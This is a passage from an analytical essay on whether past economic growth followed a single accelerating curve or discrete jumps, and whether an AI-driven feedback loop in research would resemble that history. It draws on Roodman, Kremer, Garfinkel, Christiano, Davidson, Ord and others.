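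Like Chollet, he argues that the easy discoveries are made first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Even maintaining the steady doubling of chip capacity took far more effort over time, as research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

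The semiconductor figure is less damaging to Yudkowsky's argument than it looks. With a doubling every two years, chips improved about three-million-fold over that period, so an eighteenfold rise in the effort needed means about 14% more effort for each doubling. If the researchers ran on the chips, their speed would double each time, far more than the 14% needed to keep up. With two-year doublings and constant difficulty, Yudkowsky's calculation reaches infinity after 4 years, or after about 4.7 years if difficulty rises as fast as Thorstad's figure implies.

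But faster chips are not the same as greater intelligence. Thorstad asks what "intelligence" would have to mean for artificial agents to have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, roughly the result of doubling every two years. In Yudkowsky's own example of chess, each doubling of computing power lets a fixed program search only slightly deeper, so its rating rises by roughly the same amount each time. If research ability behaves the same way, a machine could gain enormous computing power and become only a slightly better designer.

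Better software can do more with less computing power. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached about 3,200 with a fifth of the computing power. Human programmers found those improvements, and it is uncertain whether machines could keep finding comparable ones in their own design. Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that they could, because the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this argument is very simplified. It also relies on a single lineage that stopped at human intelligence, so it can't show that gains would continue far beyond that level.

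Thorstad is right that defenders of self-improvement haven't shown it would last, though his figures don't show that it would stall. If k stayed below 1, machines could take over all AI research without starting an intelligence explosion.

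## Did growth speed up before the Industrial Revolution?

No measurement can settle whether an intelligence explosion has to involve machines, but the single-curve and jumps views also differ about the historical record. The single-curve view implies that growth sped up throughout the farming era, while the jumps view implies that it stayed roughly level from the spread of farming until about 1500.

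The table compares how much the world economy would have grown under each view. The smooth curve is Roodman's, with B at 0.55, and reaches infinity in 2047. The constant rates are those of Hanson's foraging mode up to 5000 BCE and his farming mode afterward. The last column uses population, which reasonably stands in for output as long as incomes stay near subsistence. The population figures come from Kremer, except for a round 200 million in year 1.

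| Period | Growth on the smooth curve | Growth at constant rates | Growth in population, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BCE | 2.7-fold | 1.02-fold | 1.25-fold |
| 5000 BCE to year 1 | 9.5-fold | 45-fold | 40-fold |
| Year 1 to 1500 | 11-fold | 3.1-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 1500 to 1800 | 4.2-fold | 1.3-fold | 2.1-fold |

Up to 1500, the estimates look much more like jumps than a smooth curve. This evidence is weaker than it seems, partly because Roodman's full model allows for long runs of bad luck, but mainly because the ancient population figures may be badly wrong.

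### Where the numbers come from

Most of these figures trace back to the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. The economist Guinnane (2021) examines their methods in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*. McEvedy and Jones admitted that they had almost no evidence for Germany before the late Middle Ages or for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, but they gave figures for both. For Burma they cited a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards, but their estimates go back to 400 BCE.

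McEvedy and Jones seem to have filled the gaps in several ways. They worked backwards from the first census, often in suspiciously round steps, and gave similar countries similar population histories. In their data, Afghanistan has exactly half of Iran's population in every year before 1900, and 35% of all countries have the same growth between year 1 and 1000. They also estimated how many people an economy could feed and used that number as its population. Economic estimates based on these population figures therefore partly reflect McEvedy and Jones's own judgments about the economy.

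Their world total for year 1 matters most here, and they defended it by saying that it fitted the "exponentially rising curve" that everyone agreed best described population growth. But the two views differ on whether early growth was exponential. Kremer argued that the compilers' belief in plateaus could not have produced his smooth acceleration, and neither could a belief in exponential growth. But either belief could have hidden a real acceleration.

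In the 2023 version of his paper, in the Journal of Economic History, Guinnane calls many of the atlas's estimates "little more than guesses". He mainly criticises economists who use its figures for individual countries. World totals avoid some of the problems he describes, such as splitting a regional guess among several modern states, but they are still sums of guesses.

Other databases are not fully independent of the atlas. The economist Angus Maddison, who compiled population and income figures back to year 1, relied heavily on it for the period before 1500. He changed 23% of its country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. He preferred its African estimates because they assumed more dynamic growth. The History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE) also draws on the atlas.

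Kremer's earliest figures have an even weaker basis. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel traces the estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. For still earlier dates, Kremer relied on a coarse series that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960.

Output figures add little new information about this period. According to Roodman, DeLong was the first to attempt a million-year series for world output, in 1998. Roodman treats output growth before 1800 as mostly population growth, so a test on ancient output is largely a second test on the same population estimates.

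### Garfinkel's regression

Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to population estimates from 10,000 BCE onwards, adding later data points to see when acceleration became visible. With data up to 1700, the exponent could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes 0, so he could not rule out plain exponential growth, but it excludes 1, the value Kremer's basic model predicts. The exponent became significantly greater than 0 only when he included data up to roughly 1750.

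The range is too wide to show that growth did not accelerate. Garfinkel's result is compatible with an exponent of either 0.5 or −0.2. If population grows a hundredfold, the growth rate rises tenfold with the first exponent and falls by 60% with the second.

The result also depends on how much weight each data point gets, since the gaps between estimates vary from decades to thousands of years. When Garfinkel gave longer gaps more weight, the exponent was significantly above 0 for most of the record. But this was mostly due to one data point, the very slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without it, he again found no significant acceleration until around the Industrial Revolution. So the statistical case for early acceleration depends largely on a figure from the period covered by that speculative paragraph. It shows only that growth sped up when farming spread, which both views already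 accept.

Using the whole record doesn't solve the problem. Garfinkel points out that if population had not grown at all before 1700 and had then grown by a steady 2% a year, the same regression would still give an exponent above 0. Kremer's good fit over a million years could therefore come from a single jump in the growth rate.

In the discussion below Garfinkel's essay, Roodman calls this criticism overdrawn. The errors from fitting the wrong curve usually form a pattern. An S-curve that levels off in 1950, for example, would be too low in every later decade. Kremer checked his errors for such patterns, and Garfinkel doesn't address those checks in his invented example. This is a fair defence of Kremer's method, but the checks can't show whether someone guessed the ancient numbers.

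Roodman objects that Kremer added a separate random error to the growth in each period, which leaves out the lasting effects of shocks such as plagues. Roodman included these effects in his model. Garfinkel also left them out of his regression, and he accepts that a better treatment of chance might change his result.

### An exponent of 1, or any exponent above 0

Part of the disagreement was over how to define the hypothesis. Garfinkel described the hypothesis he was testing as the claim that growth rises in proportion to the size of the economy, which means B = 1. Roodman replied that the important question is whether B is above 0, because growth accelerates towards infinity at any positive value. Rejecting B = 1 shows only that Kremer's version of the hypothesis is wrong.

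Garfinkel agreed. He had started with B = 1 and revised only parts of his essay, because the archaeological graphs he was using were too rough to distinguish values much closer together than 0 and 1. He then proposed a clearer standard. Given accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700 and a realistic treatment of chance, he would call history consistent with hyperbolic growth only if the estimated exponent was not significantly below 0.5. His own range comes from much worse data and a period that starts 5,000 years earlier, and it just reaches 0.5.

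Roodman's estimate of 0.55 seems far more precise, with a standard error of only 0.05, but he fitted it to output up to 2019, including the enormous growth of the past two centuries. It is useful for describing the whole record, but it can't show that growth was already accelerating before those centuries. Data that stop at 1700 are compatible with exponents that imply very different histories.

### Running the growth backwards

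Christiano tried to avoid regressions altogether. Suppose the world economy grew fivefold between year 1 and 1700. If it had also grown at that rate for the previous 10,000 years, its total growth over those years would have been

5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000-fold

The world had 200 million people in year 1. If its population had grown as fast before then as it did afterwards, there would have been only about 15,000 people in 10,000 BCE. This is far too few, so growth must have been slower before year 1.

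But Christiano also showed how easily this conclusion disappears. If growth was only twofold between year 1 and 1500, perhaps because the estimate for year 1 is 50% off, the same calculation gives

2^(10,000/1,500) ≈ 100-fold

That leaves 2 million people in 10,000 BCE, which is entirely possible. No acceleration is needed.

His two cases end in different years, which accounts for some of the gap. If the economy grew by half between 1500 and 1700, fivefold growth by 1700 means only 3.3-fold growth by 1500, and the backward calculation falls from 13,000-fold to about 3,000-fold. Fivefold growth also looks too high for population. Kremer puts the population at 900 million in 1800, so fivefold growth by 1700 would require fewer than 180 million people in year 1.

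The next table shows how much depends on that one estimate. It keeps Kremer's figures of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, about 5 million in 5000 BCE and 420 million in 1500, and changes only the population in year 1.

| People in year 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BCE to year 1 | Doubling time, 5000 BCE to year 1 | Doubling time, year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 1,900 years | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
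| 200 million | 1,800 years | 900 years | 1,400 years |
| 230 million | 1,700 years | 900 years | 1,700 years |
| 300 million | 1,600 years | 800 years | 3,100 years |

Growth was faster after year 1 than over the whole period since 10,000 BCE if fewer than about 230 million people were alive in year 1, and slower if there were more. Christiano thinks the population estimate for year 1 could easily be off by a factor of two, which is enough to change the answer.

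The starting date matters just as much. In all of these rows, growth after year 1 was no faster than growth between 5000 BCE and year 1. The apparent acceleration comes from including the five thousand years before 5000 BCE, when farming had barely begun to affect world population.

Christiano provisionally accepted that the record from year 1 to 1500 is too unreliable to show acceleration. He added that discarding it also removes one of the main pieces of evidence against the smooth curve. The curve requires about elevenfold growth over those centuries, but the estimates show two- or threefold growth. The same unreliable data can therefore seem to support either side, depending on whether one compares them with earlier growth or with the growth the curve predicts.

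### What radiocarbon dates can add

Archaeologists can estimate ancient populations without using the atlas. They date the charcoal, bones and other remains that people left behind by measuring the radioactive carbon still in them. If a region has many more remains from one millennium than from the one before, its population probably grew. Older remains are more likely to have disappeared, so researchers also try to correct for this.

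The regional studies in Garfinkel's essay mostly show short bursts of growth, often followed by a level or falling population. The studies usually link each burst to the start of intensive farming. Over the few thousand years around a burst, growth was about as fast as in standard estimates for the period between year 1 and 1500. If these curves are right, growth in the later farming era was not unusually fast. Roodman found this regional evidence the most interesting part of the essay because it suggests that growth sped up separately in different regions during the agricultural revolution.

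Radiocarbon dates may be an unreliable guide to population growth. When people settle in villages, they may burn more wood and leave more durable objects per person, so a change in how they live can look like a rise in their numbers. For this reason, Christiano expected that he would be unable to trust the method after looking at it closely. Garfinkel gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon evidence is almost useless for this dispute. He also read growth rates off published graphs and did no statistical analysis of the underlying dates.

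The link to intensive farming may be partly circular too. Many of these regions had farms long before the burst, and Christiano suspected that researchers date the start of intensive farming by looking for the point where growth rises. Garfinkel accepted this was possible. Christiano had also simulated models in which growth accelerates smoothly apart from random shocks, and found that individual runs often look like one growth rate followed by another.

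Even perfect regional population curves would not directly show the shape of world growth. Suppose ten regions each have a million people. In every millennium, a different region takes up intensive farming and grows to 10 million, while the others stay the same. World population rises by 9 million each millennium, from 10 million to 100 million, so its growth rate falls from 90% in the first millennium to about 10% in the last. World growth slows throughout, even though every region takes off. To find out whether world growth accelerated, researchers would need to know when each region took off and how large it was.

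Genetic data are even less helpful. Geneticists can estimate a population's "effective" size from its diversity, but this estimate can move in the opposite direction from the number of people. One commenter gave the example of a tribe with better farming wiping out and replacing a distant tribe, which raises the number of people but lowers genetic diversity. Garfinkel had hoped these estimates would be at least a rough guide to population growth, but agreed that they probably were not.

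### Counting years or counting doublings

Even people who agree on the data could disagree about how much weight to give the long farming era. In Roodman's figures, the years before 1820 make up more than 98% of the time since 10,000 BCE. But output doubled about nine times before 1820 and between six and seven times afterwards, so the early period contains only 57% of the doublings.

Christiano prefers to count doublings of the economy rather than years. He thinks the wait for the next acceleration tends to be a small multiple of the current doubling time. On that assumption, steady growth between year 1 and 1500 is not very surprising, because the economy doubled only once or twice in that period. At today's pace, that many doublings would take only a few decades.

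Garfinkel's approach makes more sense if accelerations are equally likely in any century. He also has a reason to focus on the early record that doesn't depend on weighting. The competing theories all offer explanations for the well-known rise in growth over the past few centuries. Kremer's differs in predicting that growth was already rising before then, so the data from before 1500 are the real test of it. A forecaster, by contrast, would be foolish to ignore the most recent and reliable data.

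Counting doublings therefore suits a forecast better than this historical question. It also assumes part of the single-curve view, which is that an economy's pace of change depends on how fast it is already growing. But Christiano is right that one or two doublings without clear acceleration are weak evidence against the curve, even with perfect data.

### The surprise of the nineteenth century

When Roodman tested his model against each new figure for world output in turn, the figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile of the model's simulations.

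If the model were correct, the 14 results in Roodman's test would be independent and spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The chance of three in a row above 90% somewhere in such a list is about 1%. This figure somewhat overstates the case against the model, because Roodman noticed the pattern after seeing the results.

Problems in the early data also affect the test. If McEvedy and Jones smoothed away a real acceleration, the exponent fitted to the years before 1700 would be too low, and the 1820 figure would look more surprising than it should. This explanation works less well for 1870 and 1913, because the model was by then also fitted to the rapid growth up to 1820. The nineteenth century probably was a break from the earlier pattern, as Roodman concludes.

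His model, a single curve with random shocks, underestimates growth in the nineteenth century and overestimates it in recent decades. The four latest results, all since 1990, are lower than it predicted.

### Before 1500 and after

Long-run population growth must have been far slower before farming than during the farming era, even if the ancient figures are badly wrong. If population had always doubled every thousand years, the 5 million people of 5000 BCE would trace back to a single couple in about 26,000 BCE. Modern humans are much older than that, and a population ten times larger in 5000 BCE would move the date back by only about 3,300 years.

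We don't know whether growth then kept speeding up until 1500. Growth estimates look roughly flat after 5000 BCE, but that may be a result of how they were compiled. Garfinkel's preferred alternative to the smooth curve is a messy farming era in which populations rose and fell below some rough ceiling on growth. On the atlas's figures, for example, China's population doubled between 1000 and 1200, under the Song dynasty. That was faster than Europe's growth of about 50% between 1500 and 1700, but it did not last. *A note on historical economic growth* is more favourable to continuous acceleration, calling the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit", but it says better data might show a mixture of the two patterns.

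The evidence for an acceleration after 1500 is much stronger. Kremer's figures imply that between 1500 and 1800 population grew fast enough to double in about 270 years, several times faster than over the previous fifteen centuries. Some of the numbers are still poor. Estimates of North America's population before European contact, for example, range from 1.2 million to 6.1 million even after decades of research. But if world population had grown at a steady rate from 200 million in year 1 to 900 million in 1800, it would have been about 700 million in 1500, not the estimated 420 million. That is a much larger error than the one needed to erase the acceleration after year 1.

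Faster population growth didn't always mean faster technological progress. China's population more than doubled in the eighteenth century, helped by maize and potatoes from the Americas, which grew on land unsuitable for rice or wheat. But estimates that Garfinkel cites show that China's income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840, and that its industrial sector shrank by half. In the growth equation, the extra people count as acceleration whether they came from new inventions or from newly introduced crops.

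## Is the feedback behind past growth the same as the one expected from AI?

Maize and potatoes fed more people in eighteenth-century China. That increase in population counts as growth, and on Kremer's account it also sped up later growth, because more people have more ideas. Researchers who expect an AI explosion have a similar loop in mind, with computers in place of people. If the two loops are the same, there is a case for saying that the takeoff began long ago. Otherwise, only the curves are alike, and that means little, since unrelated things such as bank deposits and bacterial colonies can both grow exponentially.

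Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if every input from outside the loop, such as human researchers and chips, stayed fixed. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because some people use it so loosely that it covers nearly every technology in history. They apply the test only to AI, but it works for the human economy too.

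### How the population loop ended

For most of history, new ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) calls an input "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. Workers, tools and technology were all accumulable in a Malthusian economy, and growth there tends to accelerate, as it does in Roodman's model. This economy passes the test because, on Kremer's account, growth sped up even though land, the main outside input, stayed fixed.

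The link from output to population broke first in the rich countries. From about 1880, incomes there kept rising while birth rates fell, so extra output made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. World population growth did not peak until 1968, so the loop has two end dates, almost ninety years apart. The earlier date probably matters more for new ideas, since the richest countries produced most of them. The later one matters more for world output, because poorer countries were still adding workers and adopting existing technology.

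Machines did not restore the link, because a tractor can do the work of many farmhands but can't invent a better tractor. Rich societies gained more inventors by sending a larger share of their people into research, which can't continue forever because the share can't exceed 100%.

### Why growth held steady at about 2%

Income per person in the leading economies, usually represented by the United States, has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Davidson thinks a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones probably explains this best. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives its central equation as

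dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If it is 0.75, twice as many researchers produce only 68% more. The exponent β is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = δ·L^λ·A^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as technology advances. It stays constant only if the number of researchers rises fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, which requires

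growth rate of A = (λ/β)·(growth rate of L)

For example, if λ/β is one-half and the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 2% a year. This economy fails the test because its growth fades once the number of researchers stops rising.

On this account, income growth has stayed constant only because the number of researchers has grown exponentially for about eighty years. The United Nations expects population growth to slow during this century, which in the model slows income growth too. Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible for this reason.

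Growth may have stopped accelerating in the twentieth century because birth rates fell or because ideas became much harder to find. Davidson found that, in several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating if population had still responded to output, even with ideas as hard to find as they were, and that the fall in births would have ended the acceleration even if ideas had been much easier to find. He remains somewhat uncertain because these results come from models. The cause matters for AI because machines could replace the missing people but would face the same shortage of easy ideas.

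### How far growth has fallen below the old curve

Roodman's curve for world output has B = 0.55 and reaches infinity in 2047. The growth rate it implies for any year is 1/(B(T − t)), which for 2026 is

1/(0.55 × 21) ≈ 8.7%

At a steady 8.7% a year, output would double in about eight years. Davidson put actual growth at about 3% a year in 2021, a rate that doubles output every 23 years.

| Year | Years left before 2047 | Growth per year on the curve | Actual growth of world output per year |
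|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 82 | 2.2% | Above 5% (1960s) |
| 2015 | 32 | 5.7% | About 3% (2010s) |
| 2021 | 26 | 7.0% | About 3% |
| 2026 | 21 | 8.7% | – |

In the 1960s the world economy was growing more than twice as fast as the curve implied, so the slowdown that followed did not immediately bring growth below the curve's rate. That rate passes 3% in 1986 and 4% in 2002. Actual growth probably fell below it in the 1980s or 1990s, a century after birth rates began to fall in the rich countries. Dating the end of the old acceleration from world output therefore gives a much later answer than dating it from birth rates.

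If the feedback loop revived in 2026 and growth started to accelerate again from 3% with the same exponent, the time left would be 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. That would put the singularity around 2087 rather than at the old date.

### Putting computers in place of researchers

Like Patel, Davidson treats advanced AI as labour. If AI robots could do any task a person can do at a lower cost, reinvesting output in more robots would again increase the supply of labour, and the additional robots would produce more ideas. This would be the same feedback as before, except that the workers in the past were people. Growth accelerated then, so he expects by default that it would accelerate again.

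Another loop could run inside AI research without passing through the wider economy. To describe it, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* keeps Jones's equation but lets A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power. If AI systems do all the research, the number of researchers is computing power C times efficiency:

L = C·A

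Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

This is the growth equation again, with s = δ·C^λ and B = λ − β. If λ is greater than β, progress accelerates even on a fixed stock of chips. With λ at 0.75, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 19% if β is 0.5 and lowers it by 16% if β is 1.

Extra chips raise s but leave B unchanged, so they speed up research without making it explosive. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. AI progress can be very fast while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees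 progress accelerate.

The population loop behind past growth could accelerate under less favourable conditions than the AI research loop. In Kremer's model with α at two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people, whereas a 1% improvement in AI efficiency provides only 1% more AI labour on the same chips. The population loop therefore accelerates if 3λ is greater than β, while the AI research loop accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If λ and β are both 1, the population loop has a growth exponent of two-thirds, and the AI research loop has an exponent of zero and grows only exponentially. The comparison is rough, because A means technology in general in the population loop and software efficiency in the AI loop, and β may differ between them. But it shows that thousands of years of acceleration could be real and still be weak evidence about what AI research would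 do with a fixed number of chips.

The table sets out the loops. The first three rows follow Davidson.

| Loop | What better technology leads to | Does it add researchers? | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population, before about 1880 | More output, then more people | Yes | Accelerating |
| Leading economies since about 1880 | More output, then richer people | Not automatically | Roughly steady |
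| AI across the whole economy | More output, then more AI systems | Yes | Accelerating, if AI can replace nearly all labour |
| AI research alone | More AI labour from the same chips | Yes | Accelerating only if λ is greater than β |

An economy-wide AI feedback loop would be the old loop with a replacement for its broken link, the one from extra output to more inventors. It would still be a restart, because extra output in the leading economies has not automatically produced more inventors for well over a century. People who say that the explosion never stopped need to explain that gap. The loop inside AI research has a weaker claim to be the old one, since it could begin in a handful of companies while world output grew at its usual pace.

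### Is λ greater than β?

Jones's equation gives a rough estimate of λ/β, because the ratio equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort when progress is steady. Cunningham and colleagues take the efficiency of AI software to have tripled each year. They assume that research effort also tripled, because research staff and computing power for experiments both grew at about that pace. This puts the ratio at 1, the threshold between acceleration and fading.

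The result depends heavily on the efficiency estimate. The next table shows it for other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, with research effort still tripling every year.

| Yearly gain in AI software efficiency | Coverage of the estimate | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 |
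| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

A ratio above 1 is enough for an explosion only if AI systems do all the research. While people still do much of it, better AI adds less to research effort, so the loop is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues therefore follow the loop through general capability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests. On their figures, a 1% gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. To sustain the loop, those 0.065 points must produce another 1% gain. With λ/β at 1, each full point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%.

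Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual effect is about 9% per point. They base this on reports from staff at the AI company Anthropic that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

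That conclusion depends heavily on λ/β. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and 9% would be more than enough. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, two of the nine economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. Because estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, it is better to treat λ/β as unknown than to assume it equals 1.

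### How long one round of the loop takes

The equations so far treat feedback as continuous, but a child takes years to grow up and a large AI model takes months to train. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls the length of one round of feedback the generation time. He shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time.

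If each round takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's chip example, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Rounds of one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly. The first thousand take about seven and a half years, the first million take more than fourteen, and the total has no limit. The gain from each round matters much less, since adding the same amount every time is enough for a singularity if the rounds shorten quickly enough. If the rounds never get shorter than some minimum, growth can be faster than exponential, but it stays finite at every date.

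Ord does not discuss human births, but his result implies that a feedback loop running through them could accelerate for thousands of years but never reach infinity. Raising a new inventor took roughly twenty years in both 10,000 BCE and 1960, even though news of inventions came to travel much faster. Taking 25 years as a generation, population growth of 0.05% a year, about the average for the farming era, adds 1.3% per generation. The peak rate of 2.1% in 1968 adds 68%. The gain per generation therefore rose about fiftyfold, while the length of a generation stayed the same.

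Family size also limits how fast a population can grow. If every couple raised six children, the population would triple each generation, or grow by about 4.5% a year. The curve that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted in 1960 passes that rate in about 2004, so it would have stopped matching the real population by then even if rich parents had kept having large families. Birth rates fell before growth reached this limit, so generation time does not explain the slowdown of the 1960s. But the old feedback loop could have kept accelerating growth for only a few more decades.

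AI has much more room to shorten its rounds. Suppose each round makes AI systems 20% better. If a round takes two years, they improve by about 10% a year, but if it takes two months, they become three times as good every year.

Ord doubts that the rounds could keep getting shorter for long. He estimates that a new generation of chip-printing machines takes decades to develop and a better training method takes months. An AI agent might need only seconds to rewrite the software around it, but that software is a small part of the whole system, so the gains would probably run out soon. He suggests that growth might instead be steady at human speed, then accelerate while the rounds shorten, then settle at a much higher steady rate until progress approaches a ceiling. On a chart, this would look more like one of Hanson's jumps than the last stretch of a hyperbola.

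### Bottlenecks

Both AI loops could also stall for lack of something that AI can't supply. As Davidson describes it, a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones considers an economy in which some tasks are essential but hard to improve. In that economy, a single essential task that nobody can automate is enough to prevent explosive growth, and automating any fixed set of tasks speeds up growth only temporarily.

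Suppose every product needs equal amounts of two kinds of work, and AI makes one kind free. The workers who used to do it move to the other kind, output doubles, and then the boost ends. If this takes twenty years, it adds about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth. If AI can do nine-tenths of all work, output rises tenfold, or about 12% a year over twenty years. Both fall well short of 30% a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. But if the tenfold rise took five years, output would grow by nearly 60% a year. The case for moderate growth therefore depends on how quickly automation spreads as well as on how much work is left for people.

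The old loop also had a fixed input, land, but growth accelerated anyway. In Kremer's model, more people can always partly make up for scarce land, so a larger population produces more on the same fields. In the example above, by contrast, no amount of AI can make up for a missing human worker. Whether a scarce input stops the loop depends on how easily people can replace it with something plentiful.

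In AI research, the scarcest input may be computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If AI researchers need as many experiments as human ones do, extra AI researchers would mostly wait for chips. They cite one attempt to measure how well labour can replace experiments, and it was inconclusive. Some efficiency gains may work only in very large models. In an extreme case they describe, capabilities stop rising once developers stop increasing the computing power used for training, however good the algorithms become.

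Bottlenecks can also make an acceleration temporary. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress would be fast at first, but even if that process eventually needed no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient overall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and think such spurts are likely. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making existing software run faster.

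Higher output could fund more chips and data, which would relieve some of these shortages. Cunningham and colleagues include this in a larger version of their model, where the extra computing power adds to the feedback. They expect this economy-wide loop to be slower than the loop inside AI research.

Davidson gives several reasons to think bottlenecks might not last. The rewards for removing them would be enormous, only one country would need to remove them, and some businesses already grow by 30% a year under human management. He thought it less than 50% likely that a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but said he had spent very little time on the question. In the METR note, the two economists say the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming.

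Bottlenecks seem more likely to slow the economy as a whole than to slow AI research. Much of the economy involves physical work, and customers may insist on a human for some other work, such as care. AI research happens mostly on computers, and its results are often easy to measure. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to tasks like these is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A limited acceleration could transform mathematics and software while world output kept growing at about its usual rate.

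## How to date the start of a takeoff

If AI transformed mathematics and software while world output kept growing at its usual rate, a mathematician and a national statistician would date the start of the takeoff differently. People have likewise dated the start of the Industrial Revolution anywhere from about 1600 to the middle of the nineteenth century, and much of the spread comes from differences in what they count as a start.

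### A growth threshold

The simplest method is to pick a growth rate and find when the economy first reached it. On a hyperbolic curve, g = 1/(B(T − t)), so growth reaches the rate g at

t = T − 1/(B·g)

The table applies this to Roodman's curve for world output, with B = 0.55 and T = 2047. The last row uses the threshold for explosive growth from Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy.

| Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate | Years left before 2047 | Date |
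|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 690 years | 1,818 | 229 CE |
| 0.5% | 140 years | 364 | 1683 |
| 1% | 69 years | 182 | 1865 |
| 2% | 35 years | 91 | 1956 |
| 10% | 7 years | 18 | 2029 |
| 30% | 2.3 years | 6 | 2041 |

These dates are only illustrative, because actual growth has fallen below Roodman's curve. The curve puts world output at $500 trillion in 2037, which would require growth of about 11% a year from 2019. The 16-year margin around 2047 also applies to every date in the table.

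Someone who chose 0.1% would say that the takeoff began under the Roman Empire, and someone who chose 2% would say that it began after the Second World War. The curve can't settle the matter, because it has an end but no natural start. To see why, write u for the years left before T, so that

y = C·u^(−1/B)

where C is a constant. Now measure the time left in a unit c times as long, such as centuries instead of years. If v is the time left in the new unit, then u = c·v and

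y = C·c^(−1/B)·v^(−1/B)

This is the same curve with a different constant, and changing the unit of output removes the difference. So if a bend in the curve marked a start 200 years before the end, the same bend would also appear 2,000 years and 20 years before the end. The end date doesn't have this problem, because zero time left is zero in any unit.

Hanson's sum of exponentials, by contrast, does have definite dates, when one sector overtakes another.

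A chart of a hyperbola can still seem to show a start. On a linear scale, the line looks flat until it reaches perhaps 1% of the chart's height. With B at 0.55, this happens when the time left before the singularity is about 12.6 times what it will be at the chart's right-hand edge. The line therefore seems to take off in about 470 BCE if the chart ends in 1847, in about 1795 if it ends in 2027, and in 2022 if it ends in 2045. So growth seems to begin with the Industrial Revolution partly because people are looking at charts drawn in the past century. Determining whether there was a real break requires other evidence, such as the surprisingly high output that Roodman found for the nineteenth century.

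A threshold can still be useful if there is a practical reason for choosing it. At 1% a year, an economy doubles in about 70 years, so people can see it change within their lifetimes. But real growth can cross a threshold and then fall back. It has slowed since the 1960s, so a threshold of 4% would give the takeoff an end as well as a start.

### A break in English productivity

Statisticians can also look for the date when the growth rate changed. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, do this for productivity in England between 1250 and 1870. Nobody recorded productivity at the time, so they infer it from wages and population, which are among the best-measured figures for the period. In their simplest model,

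W = (1 − α)·A·(Z/L)^α

Here W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land and L is the number of workers. As in Kremer's model, more people on the same land means lower wages, but α is now the exponent on land instead of people.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate α from the Black Death, because plague caused most of the changes in both wages and population between 1340 and 1360. They get 0.70, which means halving the population raises wages by about 62% if productivity stays the same. They then treat lasting wage changes that changes in population can't explain as changes in productivity.

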